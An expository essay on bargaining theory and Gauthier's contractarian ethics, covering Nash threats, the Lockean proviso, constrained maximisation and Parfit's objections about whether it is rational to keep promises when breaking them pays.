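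The demand game leads to the Nash solution relative to whatever threats the parties have chosen. At the first stage, each party therefore picks the threat that will get it the best terms, even if carrying out that threat would be ruinous. By the formula above, Ann wants a/2 − b as large as possible and Bob wants it as small as possible, so their interests in the choice of threats are opposed even though both want a deal.

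A threat to raid would raise Ann's share by 3.5, half a unit because she would gain from the raid and 3 because Bob would lose. A threat to burn would lower her share by half a unit and raise it by 5, a net increase of 4.5, so she threatens to burn. Bob can lower Ann's share by 2 with a threat to raid and by 2.5 with a threat to burn, so he threatens to burn too. Ann gets 6 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 8. Her threat guarantees her at least 8 whatever Bob threatens, and his threat prevents her from getting more. Harsanyi pointed out this property of Nash's optimal threats in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues gave in 1994. Sechiyama proves that if the parties may also choose their threats by lottery, there is always a pair of threats that are each best against the other.

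Nobody burns anything in this model, because the parties reach a deal. But the threats work only if the parties would have to carry them out if the talks failed. Ann and Bob would each then do 2 better by raiding than by burning. If both are free to change their minds, neither has reason to believe the other's threat, and the disagreement point goes back to (−1, −2). This is why Harsanyi's definition of a cooperative game includes irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements. Nash's umpire has to enforce both threats and promises, and parties without an umpire can't make either binding.

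Sechiyama's example has the same feature. Two owners of mineral springs have no costs, and the market price is 10 minus twice their total output. If they act independently, each sells 5/3 units and earns about 5.56. If they restrict output together, they can earn 6.25 each. In Nash's model, each threatens to sell 2.5 units, which would drive the price to zero and leave both with nothing. Because the owners are alike, the threats give neither an advantage, and each still gets 6.25. But if his rival did sell 2.5 units, an owner could earn 3.125 by cutting his output to 1.25, so he would regret having bound himself to his threat.

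### Luke and Matthew

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite used bargaining theory to settle a question of fairness in his 1954 inaugural lecture, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the jazz trumpet. They live in adjoining rooms where they can hear each other, and both have only the same hour free each evening. Luke's payoff comes first in each cell.

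| | Matthew plays | Matthew is silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Luke plays** | 1, 2 | 7, 3 |
| **Luke is silent** | 4, 10 | 2, 1 |

Luke and Matthew do best if exactly one of them plays each evening, so they have to decide how to share the evenings. Braithwaite gave Luke 17 and Matthew 26 out of every 43. On average, that is worth about 5.19 to Luke and 7.23 to Matthew, which is 4.19 and 5.23 more than they get when both play. These gains are in the ratio 4 to 5, so they count as equal on Braithwaite's scale, where four of Luke's units match five of Matthew's.

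Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less. He would rather have both of them play than neither, and Luke has the opposite preference. The Nash solution gives Luke even fewer evenings. He gets one in 14 if the no-deal outcome is that both play, which is also the result of Nash's optimal threats. He would get 13 in 42, more than four times as many, if the no-deal outcome were silence.

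John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that dividing things according to threat advantage is no conception of justice. This counts against Braithwaite, who was offering a fair division, but not against someone who only wanted to predict what two selfish musicians would agree to. Threat advantage is a doubtful basis for that prediction too, because Matthew would not want to carry out the threat that gets him his extra evenings. If Luke is going to play anyway, Matthew gets 3 by staying silent and 2 by playing, so he would rather give way. Luke would give way to a determined Matthew for the same reason.

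### The Lockean proviso

Gauthier wanted to exclude coercion from the starting point without assuming that coercion is wrong. His rule, the *Lockean proviso*, forbids anyone to improve his own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. He adapted it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that a person taking land or goods from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier measures better and worse against what would have happened if the other person had been absent. Suppose Ann draws water from a stream and Bob, who lives downstream, gets less. She would have drawn the same amount if he had not existed, so she doesn't gain from his being there. The proviso allows this, but it forbids her to seize water he has stored.

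Under this rule, neither Ann nor Bob can use a raid or a fire to improve their terms. The disagreement point is (0, 0), so minimax relative concession, Gauthier's bargaining rule at the time, gives (7.2, 2.4).

According to *Providing for Rights*, an essay on Gauthier's starting point, past acts of predation can make it rational to accept an agreement that hardly deserves to be called just. Most people would consider that reason enough for a proviso. Gauthier could not use this reason because he meant to derive morality from practical rationality without bringing moral constraints into the contract, as Chiotis (2012) explains in *Morals by Convention*. He had to show that rational people would insist on the proviso for their own sakes. He argued, in Torek's (1994) summary, that keeping a bargain is rational only if its initial position was non-coercive.

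Gauthier illustrates this with a story in which masters force slaves to work. The force is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves, so both groups would be better off if the masters put away their whips and the slaves went on serving voluntarily. They agree to do this. But once the whips are gone, the former slaves see no reason to go on serving, because they agreed only to escape coercion.

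Suppose, for example, that Ann has enslaved Bob. After paying her guards she gets 3, and Bob gets −3. The Nash solution from that point is (10.5, 0.75), so both gain if they agree to it and she dismisses the guards. Bob is then a free man working for 0.75, although a bargain from (0, 0) would give him 3. If he demands new terms, Ann can no longer answer that his alternative is −3. If she foresees this, she will keep the guards, and both will lose the gains from the agreement. Gauthier concludes that people who want others to keep agreements voluntarily must bargain from a position they did not reach by coercion.

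### Power as the starting point

The argument depends on the guards being gone permanently. If Ann can rehire them, Bob has to compare 0.75 if he keeps serving with −3 if he stops, so he has good reason to continue.

The economist James Buchanan built his theory of the social contract on comparisons of this kind. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he begins with the natural distribution, which is what each person can hold when everyone spends effort on attack and defence. From there, people agree to disarm because fighting is wasteful. The terms last only while they stay close to what each person could expect if order broke down again. For Ann and Bob, the natural distribution would be (−1, −2) and the terms (7.5, 2.25). Binmore also rejects Gauthier's baseline. He starts from the status quo, however people arrived at it, because bargainers cannot ignore the power some of them have.

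If Ann can easily regain her power over Bob, Buchanan is right that coerced terms can last. But then Bob keeps the deal because he fears the guards, who are a form of enforcement even when Ann doesn't use them. Gauthier was trying to explain why someone would keep a deal without that fear. So his argument holds for fewer cases than he wanted, only those in which the stronger party really has disarmed or would find it too hard to rearm.

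Other critics have doubted that the proviso comes from rationality at all. The general difficulty, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, is that all moral norms are supposed to result from the agreement, so a theorist who needs earlier norms to make the agreement fair has given up the project. Koons (1994) criticises Gauthier's Lockean baseline by treating the definition of fairness as a coordination problem, in which several answers may work equally well as long as everyone expects the same one. Bob can refuse all terms that reflect Ann's strength, but Ann can just as rationally refuse all terms that ignore it.

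Gauthier replied that the proviso applies only among people who expect to gain by cooperating, and is not a moral rule owed to everyone. These people have a selfish reason to demand it, because anyone known to accept terms based on past predation invites more of it. This is also why his rational agent keeps only agreements that are close to fair, a disposition he called *narrow compliance*. The reply explains why Bob would want a policy of refusing coerced terms, but not why Ann would give in to that policy if she can wait longer than he can. The reply also implies that the proviso doesn't protect someone who has nothing to offer.

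Gauthier also argued that nobody would carry out threats like burning for their own sake, so they do not describe what would happen without a deal. This is in tension with the rest of his theory, in which agents can dispose themselves to keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it. He needs to explain why they could not dispose themselves to carry out a threat in the same way. His stronger argument is that such threats only ever make the parties worse off, so both would gain from a practice of ignoring them.

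Even if everyone accepts the proviso, the terms may favour the stronger bargainer. If Ann has twice Bob's bargaining power, the weighted Nash solution from (0, 0) is (8, 2), the same result she could have got by threatening to burn his stores. The symmetry axiom excludes this result, but philosophers disagree about whether a theory based on rationality alone may use that axiom. John Thrasher argued in 2014 that symmetry is a substantive constraint that does not follow from rationality, so theories of justice that rely on it to get a unique answer defeat their own purpose. Johanna Thoma replied in 2015 that symmetry can be derived without moral assumptions, once it is clear what question the contractarian is asking about a hypothetical agreement. Even if Thoma is right, a result about hypothetical bargainers does not show that Ann, who knows she is more patient than Bob, would give up her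 advantage in an actual negotiation.

### Leaving the table

Suppose the proviso rules out threats, but Bob could take a job elsewhere that pays him 2. If (0, 2) becomes the disagreement point, the Nash solution moves from (6, 3) to (4, 4), because it first gives Bob the 2 he could earn elsewhere and then divides the remaining gains.

But Bob cannot hold the job and bargain with Ann at the same time. A disagreement payoff is what a party gets while there is no agreement, and an *outside option* is what it gets by leaving the talks for good. If Ann offers Bob 3 and he threatens to leave for a job that pays 2, she can ignore him. The job affects the terms only if it pays more than 3. If it pays 3.5, she has to offer him 3.5, and they settle at (5, 3.5). Binmore, Shaked and Sutton defended this view in a 1989 experimental paper, writing that the ordinary agreement is "immune to deal-me-out threats"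 unless it gives somebody less than he could get elsewhere. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) quotes their paper with approval.

The rule that applies depends on why the bargainers hurry. If they hurry only because they are impatient, an outside option sets a minimum and otherwise has no effect. Vohra and Ray note that Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky studied another case in 1986, in which the talks may break down by chance and leave the parties with their outside options. Those options are then the disagreement point, so even a poor job improves Bob's terms.

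The distinction also weakens many threats. Ann would get 6 from the ordinary deal and −1 in open conflict, so if she can fight only by walking away from the deal, Bob has no reason to offer her more. Conflict changes the terms if it continues during the talks, if the talks could accidentally lead to it, or if Ann has committed herself to fighting.

Real bargainers seem to respond less to their disagreement payoffs than the formula predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, had subjects earn these payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half the sum to be divided, so that person would have lost by accepting an equal split. Subjects with a strong position still made too little use of it, whether the two sides stated demands simultaneously or negotiated freely.

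### Groups that can leave

With three or more parties, some of them may leave together. Vohra and Ray extended Nash's theory to such cases. Their solution still maximises the product of the parties' gains, but only among outcomes that no smaller group could improve on for all its members by leaving. As in Nash's theory, each party's gain is what it gets beyond its individual no-deal payoff. What a group could get by leaving only limits which outcomes are allowed.

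Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol share 12 units and get nothing individually without a deal. The solution is 4 each. If Ann and Carol could leave and earn 7 between them, nothing changes, because they already receive 8. If they could earn 9, they have to receive 9 together, so the division becomes 4.5 each for Ann and Carol and 3 for Bob.

Vohra and Ray derive this rule from versions of Nash's axioms and one new axiom. The new axiom says that if an outcome is a solution when only one other is available, there is some way of scaling up both, with the groups' threats unchanged, that keeps it a solution. They call this axiom natural and weak, but without it other rules would also satisfy the remaining axioms. The result also affects how one might defend the Nash solution morally. Some people think it is fair to let each party keep what it could get alone and split the rest. For parties who can transfer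 payoffs freely, Vohra and Ray suggest a different principle of making total payoffs as equal as possible without driving any group away.

A group's payoff from leaving may depend on what the others do afterwards. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, three countries decide how much to spend on controlling pollution, and each country's spending benefits all three. If the countries are identical, each gets about 2.67 when they all act alone and about 3.46 when they all cooperate. But a country that leaves can expect the other two to keep cooperating, because each of them gets 2.89 if they do and only 2.67 if they stop. The country that left benefits from their spending while spending little itself, and gets about 3.50.

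An agreement among all three countries would have to give each at least 3.50 to keep it in, about 10.49 in total, but it produces only 10.39. The largest agreement that can last is between two countries, although all three could do better by cooperating. Vohra and Ray assume throughout that any group can make a binding agreement, so this failure isn't caused by countries breaking their word.

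## When did Gauthier think it rational to keep an agreement?

Without an umpire, Ann and Bob are back in the prisoner's dilemma, and Gauthier did not dispute this. In the sixth chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, he asked the Foole's question about kinds of agent instead of single actions. He argued that an agent whom others can trust to keep fair agreements will often do better than one who always takes the best action available.

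Three years before the book appeared, Gauthier's *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983) distinguished two kinds of choice. In a *parametric* choice, the chooser can treat the circumstances as fixed. In a *strategic* choice, they include other people who are adjusting to the chooser. Suppose Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, she only has to estimate the odds. If Brian wants to go only when Jane is there, her choice depends on his, which in turn depends on hers. Gauthier did not object to egoists who choose parametrically, but he argued that when they choose strategically, they fall further short of their aims than some non-egoists do, as the two soldiers do when both run. His remedy was already conditional. A rational person, he held, acts on a moral principle provided that she expects others to do so too.

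### The constrained maximiser

A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement if and only if keeping it has the highest expected payoff. A constrained maximiser is willing to act on a *joint strategy*, a plan that gives each party a part to carry out. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, explains that for Gauthier a person acts on a joint strategy when she intentionally does her own part of it. The strategy may come from a contract, an unspoken understanding or a convention.

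Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, quotes in full Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximiser, which has two clauses. One clause determines which joint strategies she is prepared to follow. Her payoff if everyone did their part must be no lower than what she would get if everyone acted individually, and it must also "approach what she would expect from the co-operative outcome" under minimax relative concession. For Ann and Bob that outcome is (7.2, 2.4), so Ann is prepared to do her part in that deal and in deals close to it, though the definition does not specify how close.

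The other clause determines when she actually does her part, given that others may not do theirs. She estimates how likely they are to perform, works out what she can expect from performing herself, and performs only if this is more than she would get if nobody cooperated.

A constrained maximiser therefore keeps an agreement only if enough others are likely to keep it, its terms are close to fair and Pareto-optimal, and keeping it leaves her better off than she would be if no one cooperated. The last requirement, the *mutual-benefit condition*, also determines how many others are "enough".

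Suppose Ann and Bob have agreed on (7.2, 2.4), and Ann thinks Bob will perform with probability x. By performing she can expect

7.2x − (1 − x),

and without cooperation she would get 0. So she performs if x is above 1/8.2, or about 12%. The same calculation for Bob gives 1/3.4, or about 29%. A straightforward maximiser in Ann's place would compare performing with breaking the deal, which is worth 12x to her, and would break it at any x.

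These thresholds are so low that Ann has to keep her word to a man who she thinks will probably cheat her. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, also thinks Gauthier set the standard too low. She imagines athletes who have agreed not to take steroids, one of whom suspects a rival of planning to cheat. He may still prefer a race with one cheat to a race in which everybody dopes, so the mutual-benefit condition would require him to stay clean. She thinks his suspicion alone would give him enough reason to dope. That is how a straightforward maximiser would reason, so the example does not refute Gauthier, who wanted to describe someone who reasons differently. But it does show how easily such an agreement could break down. If the athlete believes that everyone else has the same suspicion, he will expect many cheats, and the condition will no longer require him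 to comply.

She also reads Gauthier as requiring that the actual outcome not fall too far short of what full compliance would bring. On that reading, Ann would need to be more than 12% confident in Bob. The definition's wording does not require this, because its fairness test applies only to what the terms would give Ann if everyone complied.

### What the mutual-benefit condition requires

The condition does not let Ann break a deal merely because she would gain more by breaking it, so it applies even in the Foole's best case, where Bob has already performed. Ann gets 7.2 if she keeps the deal and 12 if she breaks it. A straightforward maximiser compares these two payoffs and breaks the deal. A constrained maximiser compares 7.2 with the 0 she would get if neither cooperated, so she keeps it.

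If Ann knows that Bob is a straightforward maximiser, the condition does not require her to perform, because she would get −1 by performing, which is worse than 0. Kavka called this kind of refusal a defensive breach, and it is consistent with her disposition.

Gauthier thought it could be rational for someone to keep an agreement even if she ended up worse off than if she had never made it. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that if hail ruins one harvest, the owner of the other will share it. When they agree, neither knows whose field the hail will hit, and both can expect to gain. Then hail ruins Bob's crop. Ann now wishes she had stayed out, but she has to share. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) quotes a passage in which Gauthier accepts that a person may have to act so "that she would have been better off had she not entered into co-operation". Whether Ann should keep the agreement depends on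 whether she could expect to gain when she joined, given what she believed about the others.

Gauthier denied that constrained maximisation was just "straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise". A clever straightforward maximiser will keep many agreements to protect later business, but will break the last one if doing so has no later consequences. A constrained maximiser will keep even that one if she expects her partner to do the same.

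### When everyone can see what everyone is

Gauthier defended the disposition by asking which disposition a rational person would choose. He treated this as a parametric choice, in which the chooser takes other people's dispositions as fixed and picks the one that gives her the highest expected payoff. Nobody has to actually make this choice. Sugden notes that Gauthier called it a heuristic device for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition be the one with the highest expected payoff.

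Suppose Ann and Bob are transparent, so that each knows for certain which kind of agent the other is. If they bargain by Gauthier's rule, their dispositions lead to these payoffs:

| | Bob is constrained | Bob is straightforward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann is constrained** | 7.2, 2.4 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann is straightforward** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The payoff of 12 that tempted Ann is not in this table. She could get it only by breaking a deal that Bob kept, and a constrained Bob will not keep a deal with someone he can see is straightforward. So Ann never does worse by being constrained, and she gains 7.2 if Bob is constrained too. The same reasoning applies to Bob.

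The advantage is only weak. If Bob is straightforward, Ann gets 0 either way, so two straightforward maximisers are still in equilibrium and neither would gain by changing.

The argument also depends on transparency. If Bob can't tell what kind of agent Ann is, he will treat her the same way whatever kind she is, and she does better by breaking the deal. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Derek Parfit noticed that Gauthier's earlier article *Reason and Maximization* (1975) assumed transparency without saying so. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier replaced this assumption with *translucency*, meaning that others can detect a person's disposition better than chance, but not with certainty.

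### When detection is imperfect

Translucent agents will sometimes miss a chance to cooperate and will sometimes trust a cheat, so constraint has costs as well as benefits. To compare them, let an agent's payoffs be 1 for exploiting a partner, c if both cooperate, n if neither does, and 0 if the partner exploits it, with 1 > c > n > 0. Three probabilities also matter:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
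- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise it, and so will suffer exploitation.
- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

Each agent gets n unless something changes that. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, and with probability p the two cooperate, which gains it c − n. With probability 1 − r it meets a straightforward maximiser, who exploits it with probability q, and then it loses n. Its expected payoff is therefore

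n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn.

A straightforward maximiser gets more than n only when it meets a constrained one and exploits it, so its expected payoff is

n + rq(1 − n).

Constraint pays when the first expression is larger than the second. Dividing through by rq(c − n) gives

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/(r(c − n)).

The ratio p/q measures how good people are at detection. The first term on the right compares what an agent gains by exploiting with what it gains by cooperating. The second adds the loss from being cheated, which grows with the ratio of straightforward to constrained maximisers.

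If c is 2/3 and n is 1/3, the right-hand side simplifies to (1 + r)/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.33 |
| 90% | 2.11 |

When half the population is constrained and p is 0.9, for example, constraint pays only if q is below 0.3. (The model treats every failure of recognition between two constrained maximisers as mutual non-cooperation. If only one of them failed, it would exploit the other by mistake, and on average they would get 1/2 each. That is more than 1/3, so with these numbers the simplification makes constraint look slightly worse than it is.)

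The inequality also covers transparent and opaque agents. If agents are transparent, q is 0 and constraint is the better choice as long as there is anyone else to cooperate with. If they are opaque, p and q are equal, because a constrained maximiser responds in the same way to both kinds of partner. The ratio p/q is then 1 and constraint is never the better choice, since 1 − n is always larger than c − n. In the numerical example, p/q has to exceed 2 even when nearly everybody is constrained, so a large majority of constrained agents can't make up for very poor detection.

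At any level of detection above that minimum, the population has a tipping point. If p/q is 3, constrained people do better than straightforward maximisers when more than half the population is constrained, and worse when fewer are. Communities at either extreme will tend to stay as they are. Gauthier recognised this, and wrote that constraint would not be advantageous "in a world of Fooles". His argument explains why a mostly honest community can remain honest, but not how one could develop from a population of cheats. To conclude that ordinary people now have reason to be constrained, he needed to know how translucent they are and how many are already constrained. Sugden points out that Gauthier relied on informal speculation for both, though they are matters for experiment.

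Gauthier also expected p/q to rise, because constrained maximisers would benefit from learning to recognise one another. That is plausible, but straightforward maximisers would benefit just as much from learning to look honest, and the model does not determine which group would learn faster.

### How the terms affect the test

The same inequality applies to Ann and Bob if they represent the two sides of a large market in which half of each side is constrained. For each party, p/q must then exceed (b + 1)/d, where b is the payoff from a successful breach (12 for an Ann and 4 for a Bob), 1 is what a victim loses, and d is what the deal gives that party.

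| Deal | Rule | p/q needed for Ann | p/q needed for Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (7.2, 2.4) | Minimax relative concession | 1.81 | 2.08 |
| (6, 3) | Nash | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| (4, 4) | Egalitarian | 3.25 | 1.25 |

Cooperation needs constrained maximisers on both sides, so the larger number in each row matters. It is smallest under Gauthier's rule and by far the largest under the egalitarian solution, which leaves Ann with little to lose by becoming a straightforward maximiser. This result is attractive for Gauthier because it connects his theory of bargaining with his theory of compliance. Any other deal gives one party less than 60% of its ideal payoff, and so a stronger reason to break the deal.

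But the result depends on the standing example's assumption that a successful breach is worth as much as a party's best possible deal. If a successful breach gave Ann only 8, the numbers she needs would fall to 1.25, 1.5 and 2.25. The Nash terms would then require the least detection, since the larger of the parties' numbers would be 1.67, against 2.08 under Gauthier's rule.

### Partners nobody can refuse

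In the model, people meet in pairs, so a constrained maximiser can cooperate with one partner and refuse the next. Uzan-Milofsky objects that many real agreements do not work like this. An athlete can't stay off steroids against honest rivals while taking them against the others. A citizen can't pay tax only on behalf of those who also pay. And a straightforward maximiser can still use roads and lighthouses even when everybody has identified him.

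Gauthier could reply that the community should find ways to keep such people out. But fences and inspectors cost money, which reduces the gains from cooperating, and they are very close to the enforcement he wanted to do without. The objection is sound, and his argument is strongest for dealings like Ann and Bob's, in which each can choose whether to deal with the other.

### Refusing unfair terms

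Suppose Ann offers Bob the deal (11, 0.5) and he is sure that she would keep it. A *broadly compliant* person accepts and keeps any agreement that leaves him better off than no cooperation, so a broadly compliant Bob would accept the deal and get 0.5. A *narrowly compliant* person insists on terms that are at least close to fair, so a narrowly compliant Bob would reject the deal.

Gauthier needs the test of fairness in his definition of the constrained maximiser because he wants to show that it is in a person's interest to be just. As Koons explains, Gauthier's case for constraint shows only that it is in a person's interest to be trustworthy, and a trustworthy person may keep very unfair bargains. Gauthier argues that a population of broad compliers would attract people who demand most of the benefit. These people would keep their agreements, but broad compliers would get very little from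 them. If everyone complied only narrowly, unfair demands would fail and nobody would have a reason to make them.

Gauthier limits this insistence on fairness. In a passage that Uzan-Milofsky quotes, he says that he does not abandon narrow compliance or the Lockean proviso, but does "subordinate them to the requirement of mutual benefit". Suppose Ann can take 8 from Bob by force every year. The fair deal gives her 7.2, so she has no reason to accept it. Gauthier then allows terms that are only as fair as they can be while both still gain, which here means more than 8 for Ann and less than 2 for Bob. This concession weakens the proviso in just those cases where the stronger party has most to lose by giving up its power.

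Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a more serious difficulty, which Koons sets out in a series of games. Narrow compliance deters unjust people, but everybody benefits from the deterrence, including broad compliers who do nothing to maintain it. If a player has two potential partners, one just and one unjust, she gets 2 by being narrow and working only with the just partner, and 3 by being broad and working with both. If both partners are just, she gets 5 either way. She therefore never does worse by being broad, and sometimes does better.

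In a larger game, two players choose between being narrow and being broad, and two others choose between being broad and being unjust. If at least one of the first two is narrow, only one of the others finds it worthwhile to be unjust. If both are broad, both of the others become unjust. The middle column below gives the resulting payoffs to the first two players.

| Choices of the two players | With Gauthier's narrow compliance | With Koons's version |
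| --- | --- | --- |
| Both narrow | 2 each | 3 each |
| One narrow, one broad | Narrow 0, broad 3 | Narrow 0, broad 1 |
| Both broad | 1 each | 2 each |

In the middle column, each player does better by being broad, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each. Gauthier's remedy for the prisoner's dilemma has led to another one, over whether to refuse to deal with the unjust.

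Koons's solution is to punish the free riders too. An agent with *recursively narrow compliance* cooperates only if the terms are at least fair to it and all its partners also have recursively narrow compliance. This definition is circular, but Koons shows how to construct the disposition in steps. Level 0 is Gauthier's narrow compliance. An agent at level 1 insists on fair terms and deals only with agents at level 0, an agent at level 2 deals only with agents at level 1, and so on. An agent with the full disposition meets the requirement at every level.

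The right-hand column of the table shows the effect (only comparisons within a column matter). If both players are narrow and one becomes broad, she can deal with the unjust player but loses her fair partner, and her payoff falls from 3 to 1. Narrow compliance is stable as long as enough people are narrow. Broad compliance is also stable, because if only one player becomes narrow, her payoff falls from 2 to 0. Koons thinks it clearly rational for the two players to coordinate on being narrow, since both prefer that outcome.

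Sugden gives a reason to doubt this last step. He describes two footballers who have no time to talk. If both go left they have a 10% chance of scoring, if both go right they have an 11% chance, and otherwise they have none. Most people would find it obvious that both should go right, but each player has a reason to go right only if he expects the other to. Gauthier thought that rational individuals could add a principle that each should aim for the equilibrium that is best for all. Sugden argues that this principle does not follow from individual rationality, because it is an answer to "What should we do?", while an individually rational player asks "What should I do, given what I expect of you?"

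If Sugden is right, Koons has removed the incentive to free-ride but has not shown that rational people would become narrowly compliant. They would also need a shared idea of fairness, since each conception of fairness has its own recursively narrow disposition. A community that had settled on a conception of fairness and the matching disposition could keep both.

### A third disposition

Gauthier compared constrained maximisation only with straightforward maximisation, so he did not show that it beats every alternative. Peter Danielson, a philosopher who studied the problem with simple computer players in *Artificial Morality* (1992), proposed a rival he called the *reciprocal cooperator*, which cooperates only when it must do so to get the other's cooperation. When it meets an *unconditional cooperator*, someone who will perform whatever anyone else does, it takes the benefit and gives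 nothing back. A constrained maximiser would cooperate with that person, since both would gain.

The table below shows each row agent's payoff against each column partner when c is 2/3, n is 1/3 and the players are fully transparent.

| | Straightforward | Constrained | Reciprocal | Unconditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Straightforward** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Constrained** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
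| **Reciprocal** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| **Unconditional** | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does as well as the constrained maximiser against three of the four types and better against the unconditional cooperator. Gauthier holds that the rational disposition is the one that benefits its holder most. By that test, reciprocal cooperation is the better choice whenever there are unconditional cooperators in the population.

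Reciprocal cooperation may also make a cooperative community more stable. Among constrained maximisers, an unconditional cooperator gets 2/3 like everyone else, so nothing stops unconditional cooperators from becoming more common, and once they are common, straightforward maximisers can exploit them. Reciprocal cooperators give unconditional cooperators a reason to become less trusting. The unconditional cooperator weakens the community just as the broad complier does in Koons's games. Koons treats Danielson's proposal as level 1 of his own series, an agent who deals only with people who themselves insist on fair terms. He thinks that isn't strict enough, because agents at level 0 can still free-ride on those at level 1.

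Danielson's result is awkward for Gauthier, who wanted to derive morality from self-interest. Most people would call it unjust to cheat someone who is too trusting to retaliate. But on Gauthier's account, Ann's reason to keep her agreement with Bob is that he would not cooperate with her otherwise, and she has no such reason to keep an agreement with someone who cooperates unconditionally.

Translucency gives Gauthier a partial defence. Constrained maximisers and unconditional cooperators behave alike towards an honest partner, so they are hard to tell apart. Suppose Ann knows that her partner is one or the other, but not which. If she cooperates, she gets 2/3. If she tries to cheat, she gets 1 from an unconditional cooperator, but only 1/3 from a constrained maximiser who sees what she intends. Cheating is better for her only if the chance that her partner is unconditional is above one half.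 If constrained maximisers sometimes fail to see through her, a smaller chance is enough. Where unconditional cooperators are rare and hard to identify, Ann does best to treat them fairly, but only because she might mistake a constrained maximiser for one of them.

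## Can it be rational to keep a promise when breaking it pays?

Suppose Ann has become a constrained maximiser, someone disposed to keep fair agreements with people she expects to do the same. Bob can see this, so he agrees to a deal that gives Ann 7.2 and him 2.4, and he does his part first. If Ann now breaks the deal, she gets 12 instead of 7.2, and her choice won't affect any later dealings. Gauthier's argument about dispositions explains why it was rational for her to become a constrained maximiser. To conclude that she should now keep the deal, he also needs the premise that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

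Much of the criticism of Gauthier concerns this step. A critic can accept that Ann benefits from being trustworthy and still think she would be irrational to give up 4.8 when the time comes.

### The coconut and the robber

Gauthier argues that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests this step on a disposition unrelated to keeping promises. Two men live on a desert island and can read each other's characters perfectly. One has a bomb and regularly threatens to set it off, hoping to make the other his slave. The other man can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats. He does so because the bomber will notice the change, which is likely to protect him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other man hands over a coconut. The other man had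 good reason to acquire his disposition, so by Gauthier's step it is rational for him to refuse, even though he will die.

In *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier accepted this conclusion. He later weakened the step, and Parfit suggested that he would have to weaken it again.

| Version | It is rational to act on a disposition if... | What it implies about the coconut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | the agent had good reason to expect it to improve his life when he acquired it | Refuse |
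| B | the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it improved his life | Hand it over, unless the disposition did more good earlier than it will now do harm |
| C | the agent has reason to believe that having it is improving his life now | Hand it over |

Version B still faces the problem if the disposition saved his life some years ago. Acquiring it has then been good for him on the whole, so version B implies that he should refuse, even though the disposition is about to get him killed. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he could hand over the coconut and soon be free. It is hard to see why he should die just because the disposition was once useful.

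Version C gives the right answer here, but Gauthier can't use it to defend promises. Being trustworthy helps Ann while Bob is deciding whether to deal with her. Once he has done his part, it only costs her money, unless she is negotiating another agreement at the same time. Her best disposition at that point is a willingness to cheat, and version C implies that she should act on it.

Parfit's other main example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has no reason to stay. Under the drug, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replies that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit therefore changes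 the case so that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The mad acts now achieve nothing, but on Gauthier's view they are still rational, because they come from a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

A less violent case has the same structure. Someone offers Ann a year's income to swallow a pill that will, for one evening, dispose her to throw her shoes into the river whenever a church bell rings. She gets the money as soon as she swallows the pill. Taking the pill is clearly rational, but throwing away her shoes is not, because the payment doesn't depend on her doing so.

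These examples refute the step as a general principle. They count less against applying it to promises, because Ann's reason for keeping her word might be one that the drugged man lacks. Gauthier therefore needed either a separate argument for his view of rationality or a narrower principle.

### Does a useful belief have to be true?

One of Gauthier's arguments was that people do better if they accept his view that it can be rational to keep a promise when breaking it pays. Someone who thinks it would be irrational to carry out an intention may be unable to form it. If Ann believes that she ought to cheat when the time comes, she can't sincerely promise Bob that she won't, and he will notice.

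Parfit replies that this would show only that the belief is useful. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for holding particular beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that the beliefs could still be false. In an early version of the argument, he began with the ordinary theory, on which an act is rational if it has the best expected result for the agent. He noted that, on this theory, it is rational to adopt his own, and concluded that his own was true. Shelly Kagan pointed out that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because they conflict, and if the ordinary theory is false, it gives no support to Gauthier's.

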